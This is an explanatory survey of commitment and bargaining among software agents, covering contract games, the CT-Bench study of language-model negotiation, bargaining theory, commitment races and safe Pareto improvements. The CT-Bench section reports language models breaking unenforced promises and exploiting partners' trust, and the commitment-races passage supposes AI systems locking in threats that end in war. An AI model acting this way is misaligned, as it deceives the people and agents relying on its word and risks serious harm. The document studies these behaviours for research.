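- **Conditional yield.** A agrees to go first if C commits outright to checking A's report. C may still wait for B's help before it does the work.

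The all-or-none method, which comes from database systems, suits agents that distrust each other because none of them has to drop its condition alone. The acceptance stage of the Markov commitment game works in much the same way, but it settles only what the agents owe. One agent still has to do its check first and rely on the others to keep their commitments. The all-or-none method also fails when the order matters, for instance if company policy forbids a merchant from shipping before receiving payment.

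A coordinator can also stop working or delay agents that are ready to proceed. Wan and Singh therefore sketch a version without one. Each agent tells the agents it depends on that it is waiting for them, and they pass its name to the agents they depend on. An agent that receives its own name is in a circle and can then decide whether to yield.

Commitments about commitments can be circular too. If A will commit only once B has committed, and B only once A has, neither ever commits. Wan and Singh mention this case but leave it aside. The all-or-none method avoids this deadlock as long as a "yes" to the coordinator binds no agent until every agent has said yes.

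### Should an open offer bind its maker?

An agent that negotiates with several others at once can easily offer the same thing twice. This happens when software agents schedule meetings for people. *Unsupervised Surrogate Agents and Search Bias Change in Flexible Distributed Scheduling* (Sen and Durfee, 1995) describes how these agents negotiate. The host's agent proposes one or more time slots, and each invitee's agent accepts, declines or suggests others. If everyone is free for one of the slots, the host's agent tries to confirm it. Otherwise, it starts another round.

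After proposing Tuesday at ten, the host may receive a request for another meeting before everyone has answered. It then has to decide whether that time is still available. Sen and Durfee (1994), in *Adaptive surrogate agents*, distinguish "committed" agents, which block a time in their calendars as soon as they propose it, from "non-committed" agents, which leave the time free until everyone has agreed.

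Blocking a proposed time makes it likely to still be free when the others accept, but it can tie up much of the calendar. If a host proposes three possible times and two invitees each suggest two others, the three agents are holding seven slots for one meeting. They may have to turn down other meetings for slots they never use. Without blocking, all of these slots stay open, but an invitee may accept a time that has just been filled, and the agents have to start again. Sen and Durfee found that no combination of scheduling strategies was best in all circumstances. Results depended on conditions such as how busy the system was and the size of the organisation, so they wanted agents to adapt their strategies to the conditions.

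The host could unblock a blocked slot without wronging anyone, so it isn't quite a commitment in the sense used here. The rules about offers determine whether the host owes the slot to the invitees.

Agents with opposed interests have another reason to be careful about binding offers. Suppose the merchant offers its goods for $10 and must keep the offer open for a week. The customer can spend the week looking for a better price and accept the offer if it doesn't find one. If someone else offers $12 in the meantime, the merchant has to refuse or break its commitment. But if the merchant may withdraw whenever it likes, the customer can't safely turn down other sellers or arrange its work around the delivery. A binding offer with a short deadline gives the customer time to answer and limits what the merchant can lose.

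### Paying for cooperation

The agents so far have traded one task for another, or goods for a price. An agent can also commit to paying if it fails to cooperate, or to paying another agent for cooperating. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies such contracts between reinforcement learners. A contract is a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the situation and the agents' actions, and whatever reward one agent gives up, others receive. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the agents accept it.

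In the report-checking game, A could propose that any agent that defects pays the other 2.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now each agent's best reply whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect, because an agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. If either agent rejects the contract, both expect to defect and get 1, so both have a reason to accept.

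The agents remain free to defect. They have committed only to the payment, which is transferred automatically, so they can't break the contract. In the model, someone must therefore be able to observe the agents' actions and collect the money, but nobody has to be able to force an agent to do its job.

Payments also make some deals possible that an exchange of actions can't. In the game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if a nearby river is clean, but they earn nothing for cleaning it. The best arrangement is for one agent to clean while another eats, but no selfish agent would commit to cleaning for free. If the eater commits to paying for each piece of waste removed, both can gain. Payment also helps in the game where one agent could give up 1 so that the other gained 2. They couldn't agree on a plan for a single round without payment, but if the second agent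 paid the first 1.5, each would gain 0.5.

The payment has to be an obligation, because once the river is clean, the eater has no reason to pay, and the cleaner can foresee this. Earlier researchers let agents give each other rewards whenever they liked, but Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that such gifts don't change a game's Nash equilibria.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough choice of contracts, selfish agents maximise their total reward in every *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. This is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every situation the game could reach. That requirement rules out empty threats, such as an agent's threat never to clean the river even if it would gain from cleaning under a contract.

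The argument can be followed with the report-checking payoffs, with A as the proposer:

1. B gets 1 without a contract, so it rejects anything that gives it less.
2. The highest possible total is 6, so A can get at most 6 − 1 = 5.
3. A can reach 5 with a contract that sets a heavy penalty for defecting and charges B 2 for signing. Both cooperate and get 3, and the fee then leaves A with 5 and B with 1.
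4. B is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If it refused, A could lower the fee by a tiny amount to win it over. However little A gave up, it could have given up less, so A would have no best offer. Refusal therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.
5. A can't get 5 if the total is below 6, so A always proposes a contract that leads to the best total.

The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state of the game. In general, the contract must also be able to refer to each agent's actions, though the resulting state is enough if it always shows who departed from the plan. Penalties may be as large as the most an agent could earn in the entire game, which is 100 if an agent can earn at most 1 per step and each later step counts for 1% less than the one before. An agent with a small budget couldn't credibly agree to such a penalty, but milder ones are often enough, as in the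 table above.

Finally, the theorem requires that only one agent make proposals. Christoffersen and colleagues show that it can fail if the right to propose passes from one agent to another during the game. An agent may then steer the game towards a position where it would lose less by refusing, to get better terms when the other agent proposes. The theorem therefore covers take-it-or-leave-it offers but not ordinary haggling with counter-offers.

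It also gives the proposer the entire gain. This doesn't matter if all the agents belong to one owner. Otherwise, a fairer split needs another rule, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, but warn that this may lower the total gain.

#### What the learners did

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight learners in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, Cleanup, a public goods game, an apple-picking game called Harvest in which greedy agents stop the apples from growing back, and a traffic game. In the last, an ambulance loses 100 points for every step it is delayed and the cars ahead of it lose 1, so the ambulance can offer them points to let it through.

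In the prisoner's dilemma, learners with contracts reached the highest possible total reward in groups of every size, while learners without contracts and learners that could only give gifts did far worse. Ordinary training worked less well in the larger versions of Cleanup, apparently because agents were choosing contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept.

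In nearly all versions of Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, agents using this method did at least as well as a single learner that controlled everyone. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way. The agents sometimes beat the single learner because it had too many combinations of actions to explore and fell short of the best total.

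The learners had a much easier negotiation than the theory describes. The researchers wrote a suitable contract for each game and left only one number open, such as a price between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste. In the negotiation phase of the two-part training, only two randomly chosen agents decided whether to accept a contract, so most agents in a group of eight had no veto at that stage. The success in the prisoner's dilemma also conflicts with the later experiments on Markov commitment games, where learners with payment contracts failed to agree and ended in mutual defection. Whether learners find a good contract seems to depend heavily on how they are trained.

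### CT-Bench: language models that write their own contracts

In July 2026, Wyse and colleagues tested whether language models can negotiate the terms themselves, using CT-Bench, the game described earlier in which a player must give up a chip of the same colour to enter a square. Two players start in one corner of a board of sixteen squares and try to reach the opposite corner. One player starts with fourteen red chips and the other with fourteen blue, and each also has two green chips for the goal. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing. If both take the shortest route, they score 140 points in total.

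On 20 of the 80 boards, each player could finish alone. On another 20, each needed exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed Red's help. The instructions told the models to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit.

In the main version, players can't swap chips and can only promise to pay for a number of each other's later moves. Nobody enforces these promises. Before the game starts, the players may also have up to eight turns to negotiate an enforced contract, which comes in three types:

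- **Coded tile contracts** list which squares each player will pay for. A separate language model turns the conversation into structured data, and both players must confirm it. The game then transfers the chips automatically. A player that can't provide a promised chip scores zero.
- **Natural-language tile contracts** cover the same kind of deal, but the agreement stays in the form of the conversation. The separate model, acting as a judge, rereads the conversation at each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
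- **Coded points contracts** say how many points, up to 20, each player will give the other if it reaches the goal. The game transfers the points at the end.

The first table shows how often each model broke its unenforced promises when there was no contract. It also compares the players' joint reward, as a share of the maximum, with and without a coded tile contract.

| Model | Promises broken | Joint reward, no contract | Joint reward, coded tile contract |
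|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% | 93% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% | 88% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 66% | 90% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 52% | 82% |
| All models | 32% | 77% | 89% |

The average improvement comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without a contract. The other three either had little room to improve or didn't improve. Llama Scout earned 84% although it broke more than half its promises, so breaking promises often doesn't always ruin the result.

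| Arrangement | Joint reward | Both players finished | Remaining promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Coded tile contract | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language tile contract | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Coded points contract | 78% | 62% | 30% |

The coded tile contracts didn't make the models much more trustworthy. The models still broke 29% of the promises that the contract didn't cover, but they made 38% fewer such arrangements because the contract had already secured some of the squares they needed. Contracts helped less in another version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot, raising the joint reward only from 81% to 84%. This makes sense, because an immediate swap leaves little time for anyone to go back on it.

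#### Why contracts in ordinary language did worse

On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 79% of games with coded tile contracts, 61% with no contract and only 46% with natural-language contracts. The natural-language terms weren't noticeably worse than the coded ones. Both kinds of tile contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so they usually had to arrange more help during the game.

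With a natural-language contract, the models often failed to do so. They proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 proposed and 1.4 accepted under coded contracts. When a model turned down a trade, it cited the existing contract in its written reasoning as a reason it didn't need the trade in 94% of cases, against 74% under coded contracts. The models seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it covered everything. A coded contract may have made the gaps easier to see, because both players had to read and confirm a list of squares.

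Mistakes by the judge are a less likely explanation. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among 1,155 moves the judge had approved. That check doesn't measure how often it wrongly rejected moves, but the players used about as many covered squares under both kinds of tile contract.

#### Stronger and weaker players

On the boards where only Blue needed help, coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red could have ended up with more chips by asking Blue to pay for some of Red's squares, but the models rarely found such deals. Both players did better than they would have alone in 6% to 10% of games with a contract, depending on the contract type, and in no games without one.

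Points contracts were much more one-sided. On 39% of these boards, only one player received anything for the other's success. When GPT-4.1 could see its partner's position and chips, the stronger player could tell how badly the other needed its help, and it negotiated a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it couldn't see them.

Points contracts did slightly reduce one kind of cheating. On some boards, one player controls the colour of both squares next to the goal. Once its own route is secure, that player has no reason to keep a promise to pay for the other's move onto one of those squares. Players in this position broke 30% of such promises without a contract and 21% with a points contract, which can give them a share in the other player's success.

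#### When the two players use different models

In these games, each model played a copy of itself, usually once per board for each arrangement. Only GPT-4.1 played every board five times. The ranking of the contract types stayed the same in its games, but the share of natural-language games that both players finished changed by ten percentage points. All six models date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

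Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models on the boards where each player needs the other. The table gives the average scores, with the first mover listed first.

| Players | No contract | Coded tile contract |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
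| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |

When Qwen moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves and then stopped cooperating, keeping only 6 of its 102 promises. When Qwen moved second, it turned down trades that would have helped it, and both players usually failed. Enforced contracts made both models better off in either order. Qwen gained almost 14 points from a contract that prevented cheating, even in the order where its cheating had succeeded.

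GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 needed enforcement less. Haiku kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 kept 70% to 78% of its own. With a coded tile contract, their combined score fell by 10 points in one order and almost 14 in the other. Most of the loss fell on GPT-4.1, which could no longer accept Haiku's help and then skip some of what it had promised in return.

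## Which commitments to agree on and who gains more

Even if a marketplace enforces whatever A and B sign, they still have to decide what to sign. The commitment folk theorem leaves this open, since it supports a wide range of deals.

Suppose the agents can add payments to the report-checking deal, so that different packages of obligations divide the 6 points in any way they like. Without a deal, each gets 1. Both would therefore prefer a deal to no deal whether A gets 2 and B gets 4, each gets 3, or A gets 4 and B gets 2. But in choosing among these packages, every extra point for one agent comes from the other.

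### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such packages. For each package, work out how much each party gains over its disagreement point, then multiply the two gains. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the package with the highest product. If A gets x, B gets y, and their disagreement payoffs are a and b, it maximises

(x − a)(y − b)

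The table shows the product for several ways of splitting the 6 points.

| A's and B's payoffs | Product if A gets 1 without a deal | Product if A gets 2 without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 × 2 = **4** | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 | 1.5 × 1.5 = **2.25** |
| 4 and 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

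With the original payoffs, the solution gives each agent 3 points. The last column applies if A finds another agent willing to check its report roughly, so that A could get 2 points without B's help. The solution then gives A 3.5 points and B 2.5. Both gain 1.5 from the deal, but A ends up with more because it has a better alternative, even though it never uses it.

Agents don't always share the gain like this. On the one-sided boards in CT-Bench, the player that couldn't finish alone got almost all the benefit of coded contracts.

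Nash showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four assumptions:

- No other package would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- If the two parties are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Measuring a party's payoff on a different scale, such as cents instead of dollars, doesn't change which package is chosen.
- Removing packages that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

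The fourth assumption is the most disputed. Suppose A's owner cannot accept any package worth more than 3.5 to A. Nash's solution is still 3 each, because that package is still available. But A's best possible gain has dropped from 4 to 2.5, while B's is still 4, and B might argue that the solution should therefore shift in its favor.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, supports B's position. It gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. Here that fraction is about 62%, so A gets 2.54 and B gets 3.46. Both rules are reasonable, but if A insists on Nash's and B insists on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, their demands total 6.46 points when only 6 are available.

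### Demands that an agent can't take back

An agent can also use its ability to bind itself as a bargaining tactic. Before the talks begin, A could bind itself to accept nothing below 4 and make sure B knows. B can then have 2 with a deal or 1 without one, so it takes 2. But B can use the same tactic. The table assumes that the agents settle on 3 each if neither binds itself.

| | B demands 4 | B stays flexible |
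|---|---|---|
| **A demands 4** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A stays flexible** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

If both bind themselves, their demands add up to 8, no deal is possible, and both end up at the disagreement point. This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each agent does better by demanding 4 if the other stays flexible, and by staying flexible if the other demands 4. If each binds itself half the time, neither can do better by changing its own odds. They then fail to reach a deal in a quarter of their meetings and average 2.5 each, half a point less than if both had stayed flexible.

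The economist Thomas Schelling made this tactic famous. He wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. If the seller knows this and would rather sell for $16,000 than not at all, she has to accept.

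The seller can undermine the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it, pointing out that otherwise she will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The tactic therefore works best if the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating. A buyer can get a similar effect by sending an agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000 and can't contact him for new instructions. Software agents with fixed instructions fit this description well.

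Schelling also saw how the tactic could fail. If two people bargain by letter and an offer binds its sender as soon as they sign it, each may sign before the other's offer arrives, leaving them bound to incompatible offers. A person who can't receive messages has an advantage if the other person knows this, because no message can deter them.

### What it costs to back down

The demands in the table were impossible to withdraw. Later economists studied what happens if a party can back down at a cost. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes two of the main models. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two players announce demands at the same time, before either knows what backing down would cost. If the demands clash, each player learns its own cost and then decides whether to back down. Crawford used the model to show how commitment tactics can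 lead to wasteful disagreements.

In Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model, both players know from the start the penalty each would bear for conceding, and the penalty rises with the size of the concession. The players reach an efficient agreement, and a player gets a larger share if its penalty for conceding further is higher.

Dutta combines Crawford's two stages with Muthoo's known, rising costs. Suppose each point that A concedes from its announced demand costs A an extra k points, and each point B concedes costs B an extra m points. The possible agreements are those in which

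m/(1 + k) ≤ B's gain / A's gain ≤ (1 + m)/k

The table applies this to the split of 6, where the agents have 4 points to gain.

| A's cost per point conceded | B's cost per point conceded | A's possible payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.33 to 3.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.00 to 4.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.90 to 3.10 |

Doubling A's cost raises both the lowest and the highest payoff A can expect. Raising both agents' costs narrows the range of payoffs. If the costs are extremely high, only one division is left, and it splits the gains in proportion to the costs. This matches a third rule, Kalai's proportional solution, rather than Nash's.

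Very greedy demands fail in this model because they leave the other side with little to lose. If A demands nearly all of the gain, B can respond with a demand that B would lose more by abandoning than it would gain by accepting A's offer. B is then certain to stand firm, while A still has enough at stake to prefer backing down.

#### Permanent and temporary commitments

In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied commitments that can't be reversed. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) summarises their result. If commitments are easy to make, permanent and might fail, both sides may be unable to avoid making aggressive, incompatible ones. Each hopes that its own attempt will work and the other's will fail. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working, both succeed a quarter of the time, in which case there is no deal.

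Miettinen and Perea change one assumption. In their model, players incur a small penalty for committing, and a commitment lasts for only one round of offers. The players now agree immediately, and the one who responds to the first offer does slightly better than the one who makes it. The proposer has no reason to commit, since it will see the responder's commitment before making an offer. The responder can therefore commit to a share that leaves the proposer only as much as it would get by waiting. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10%, the proposer gets about 47% and the responder 53%, assuming that many rounds are possible and the penalty is close to zero. In the standard model without commitments, these shares are reversed.

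In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) study commitments that lapse at random. Both parties start with incompatible demands and hold out until one party's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. A marketplace could therefore limit this kind of conflict by letting agents' commitments to their demands lapse quickly, while still enforcing the deals they reach.

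People use the tactic less aggressively than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One person proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In theory, responders who could commit beforehand to a minimum share would demand 10 euros, but they usually asked for about half. When both people could commit, both tended to commit to an even split. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions reached nearly 100% efficiency, while pairs in which neither person could commit still lost a noticeable amount to rejected offers.

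Chlaß and Miettinen think a concern for equal opportunity and a tendency to return good or bad treatment best explain this. An AI agent told to maximise its owner's payoff may have neither.

### Commitments that usually fail

Real negotiators often announce demands that nobody expects them to stick to. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur mentions wage talks in Germany in 2015, where a union asked for a 5.5% rise, employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%. He shows that even very weak commitments can determine how parties divide the gain.

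In his model, each party announces a demand and tries to commit to it, but the attempt works only with a small probability e. The other party sees the attempt but not whether it worked. If the demands clash, a party that isn't bound can insist or compromise. If both compromise, they meet in the middle.

For the split of 6, let g be the gain that each agent demands, out of the 4 points available. In equilibrium, an agent that isn't bound is indifferent between insisting and compromising:

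(1 − e)g = e(4 − g) + (1 − e) × 2

On the left side of the equation, the agent insists and gets its demand unless the other agent is bound. On the right side, it compromises and gets what the other agent has left for it if that agent is bound, and half of the total gain otherwise. The solution is g = 2 + 2e. If commitments work 5% of the time, each agent demands a gain of 2.1, or a payoff of 3.1. They usually compromise on 3 each, and both are bound in only one of every 400 meetings on average.

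As e approaches zero, the demands approach the Nash bargaining solution. The side whose commitments succeed more often gets more. For example, if A's attempts succeed twice as often as B's, A gets about 3.67 and B gets 2.33.

Better haggling skills have the opposite effect. If A is good at pulling a compromise towards its own demand, it gains more from compromising and is less likely to insist. B can then safely ask for more at the start.

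Tatur also lets the penalty for breaking a commitment vary. The outcome depends mostly on how often an agent faces some penalty, and a larger penalty often brings no further benefit. His result gives some support to Nash's rule as a prediction for agents with weak and roughly equal commitment devices. It doesn't apply to agents whose commitments nearly always hold, because many different divisions are then possible.

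### Promises and threats

A promise and an irrevocable demand both bind the agent that makes them, but they differ in who can release it. If A promises to check B's report, B can release A from the promise. But B must not be able to release A from a commitment to accept nothing below 4, or the tactic would fail. Schelling therefore describes such a demand as a commitment to a third party, "real or fictitious". The third party might be someone who has taken a bet with A, or an audience that would think less of A for giving way. An agent can also bind itself with a program that nobody can change, without owing anyone anything.

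Schelling says an agent needs to make a promise whenever a deal leaves it with a reason to cheat. He points out that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be sued.

A *threat*, in the sense that needs a commitment, is an agent's declaration that it will do something harmful that it would otherwise have no reason to do. Suppose A says that without a deal it will flood B's server with requests, which would make A lose half a point and B lose two. This is a threat because A would be better off not flooding the server even if B refused the deal. If A says instead that it won't check B's report without a deal, that isn't a threat, because A is only describing what it would do anyway.

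If B believes the threat, the disagreement point drops from 1 each to 0.5 for A and −1 for B. The Nash bargaining solution then moves from 3 each to 3.75 for A and 2.25 for B. A gains because carrying out the threat would hurt B more than A. A bargaining rule that starts from the disagreement point can therefore reward an agent for making disagreement worse.

Promises and threats also differ in when they become a burden. A promise that persuades the other side has to be kept, while a successful threat never has to be carried out. Carrying out a failed threat hurts both sides and no longer achieves anything. Both sides would then like to undo the threat, but may disagree about how, because each way of undoing it leads to a different deal.

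Schelling suggests that an agent can defend itself against a threat by acting before anyone makes one, committing to a course of action that a threat can't change, or making itself unreachable. For example, B could sign an irrevocable contract with another checker. These defences only work if the other agent learns of them before it commits to the threat.

### The race to commit first

Schelling observed that people and nations had no simple, universal way of making such commitments. AI agents might have one if they can change their own code and prove what it will do. Kokotajlo (2019) worries in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that they would then rush to commit before understanding the consequences.

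His argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself unless its reputation matters enough. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control much of what the other does. The order depends on which commitments an agent has learned about by the time it makes its own, not on clock time.

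This gives each agent a reason to commit before it learns more about the other, although they would all do better if everyone took time to think. Two agents that commit this early can get stuck with a result that is terrible for both.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two powerful AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. The capped version of the split of 6 shows how this could happen even if neither is greedy or badly informed about the payoffs. A thinks it is entitled to 3, B thinks it is entitled to 3.46, and each sees the other as demanding too much.

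Kokotajlo considers three objections:

- **Intelligent agents would see the danger.** They might, but they also have a reason to commit early, before they have thought it through. They may therefore make the commitment when they are less wise than they will be later.
- **Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people.** People can't rewrite themselves, and their reputations usually matter. An AI system might find it easier to make a lasting, credible commitment and have less to fear from retaliation. People also do fight, especially where there is no government.
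- **An agent that fell for this argument would fall for other bad reasons to hurry, and would be too foolish to be dangerous.** He hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it.

He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. An April 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an agent could resist another's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

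The argument is strongest for agents that can bind themselves permanently, prove it, and never need each other's goodwill again. Most current agents trade on platforms whose owners can cancel a commitment or ban whoever made it. A platform could also require a waiting period before a demand became binding, so that agents with incompatible demands could withdraw them. Agents might then compete over who withdraws last, but neither would be bound before learning the other's demand.

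### Making disagreement less costly

A and B may also disagree about what will happen if they don't reach an agreement. In the demand game, suppose each expects the other to give way. Each then expects to get 4, so an offer of 3 looks like a loss to both. They can't both be right, but no division of 6 points will satisfy both. An agent also has a reason to say it expects the other to give way when it doesn't.

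Anyone comparing two games faces the same difficulty. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The answer depends on how they would play Chicken, which may be impossible to know.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this in 2022. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the game so that nobody ends up worse off than in the original, however they would have played it. Suppose two countries would go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Both countries would avoid the losses from fighting, and they wouldn't have to agree beforehand on which is stronger, as long as the lottery can use the true odds.

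#### Playing with tokens

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct such improvements with *token games*. The players sign a binding agreement about what to do for each combination of words they might choose, and then choose their words, which have no effect by themselves. In one example, the original game is Chicken with an extra action for the second player, "concede", which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving, so it would never normally concede.

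| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", the agreement requires the second to concede, which produces payoffs of 8 and 0. The first player then pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. The other two results without a clash work the same way, with payments of 5 and 4. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them actually dare with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

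Every payoff in the last column is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which choices a player prefers, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve. The guarantee depends on the assumption that people will play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. If it holds, neither player can lose by using tokens, and at least one gains unless the original outcome already gave both the most they could get.

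The assumption is plausible for agents that reason only about payoffs, but less certain for language models, which may also react to how a game is worded.

Even with tokens, a player who dares while the other swerves gets more. Both players want to be the one who dares, and tokens don't determine which of them should swerve.

This method also doesn't work for every game. In the demand game, the outcomes (4, 2) and (2, 4) already use all 6 points, so an improvement can't change either of them. Any rescaling that leaves an agent's payoffs of 4 and 2 unchanged leaves all its other payoffs unchanged too, so a clash still gives each agent 1.

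Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can help in nearly every game where the players' total isn't fixed. In the demand game, suppose the outsider believes that A and B will clash a quarter of the time:

1. A and B sell the outsider a contract that pays 4 points if their tokens clash. The contract is worth 1 point on average, so they charge 1 and keep half each.
2. They choose their tokens, "demand 4" or "stay flexible".
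3. Whatever they choose, they then check each other's reports and earn 6 points.
4. If the tokens clash, each keeps 1 and the outsider gets the other 4. Otherwise they divide the 6 points as the tokens specify.

Each agent gets half a point more than it would have got in the demand game, whatever happens, so its incentives are the same as before. The agents never waste the gain from cooperating. The outsider takes a risk, because A and B could secretly agree not to clash and then keep the price of the contract.

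In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods made safe improvements more common and larger, and payments between the players helped the most.

#### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that read each other's code can reach a better outcome than a clash without an outsider or a joint agreement signed in advance. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two assistants scheduling a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

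A renegotiation program contains a default program, such as "always insist on slot 1", and a rule for replacing bad results with better ones. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. It applies both programs' rules to that result. If they give the same replacement, it does its part in it.
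4. If they give different replacements, it acts as it would have done in step 2.

If both assistants have a rule that replaces a clash with slot 3, their owners get 1 each instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every player will prefer some renegotiation program to its default program under two conditions. The player must be certain that others won't treat its program worse just because it can renegotiate, and it must choose the renegotiation program when both seem equally good. The first condition could fail if some agents see any willingness to renegotiate as weakness and punish it. The proof also assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly.

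The two sides still have to choose the same replacement. If the first assistant wants to replace every clash with slot 1 and the second wants slot 2, their rules don't match and nobody meets. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this difficulty, known as the *SPI selection problem*. The parties face the original bargaining problem again, but now over how to improve on a clash.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. They take the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without hurting the other. In the scheduling example, this is 1 for each owner, the payoff from slot 3. A player loses nothing by agreeing to replace a clash with these payoffs, because the other side gets no more than it would from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. Under assumptions similar to those of the first result, players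 who choose what they believe is best for them will therefore get at least this much.

The result compares programs while holding fixed what a player believes about the other side. If everyone knows that clashes have become less harmful, they may make bolder demands. Suppose the only efficient outcomes in the demand game are the three in its table, so that each agent's lowest efficient payoff is 2, and the agents' programs replace a clash with an outcome that gives each agent 2. An agent that demands 4 now gets 4 if the other stays flexible and 2 if the other also demands 4, while an agent that stays flexible gets 3 or 2 in the same cases. Both may therefore demand 4 and get 2, less than the 2.5 they averaged when clashes were more harmful and each demanded 4 only half the time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games avoid this effect by keeping the agents' incentives the same.

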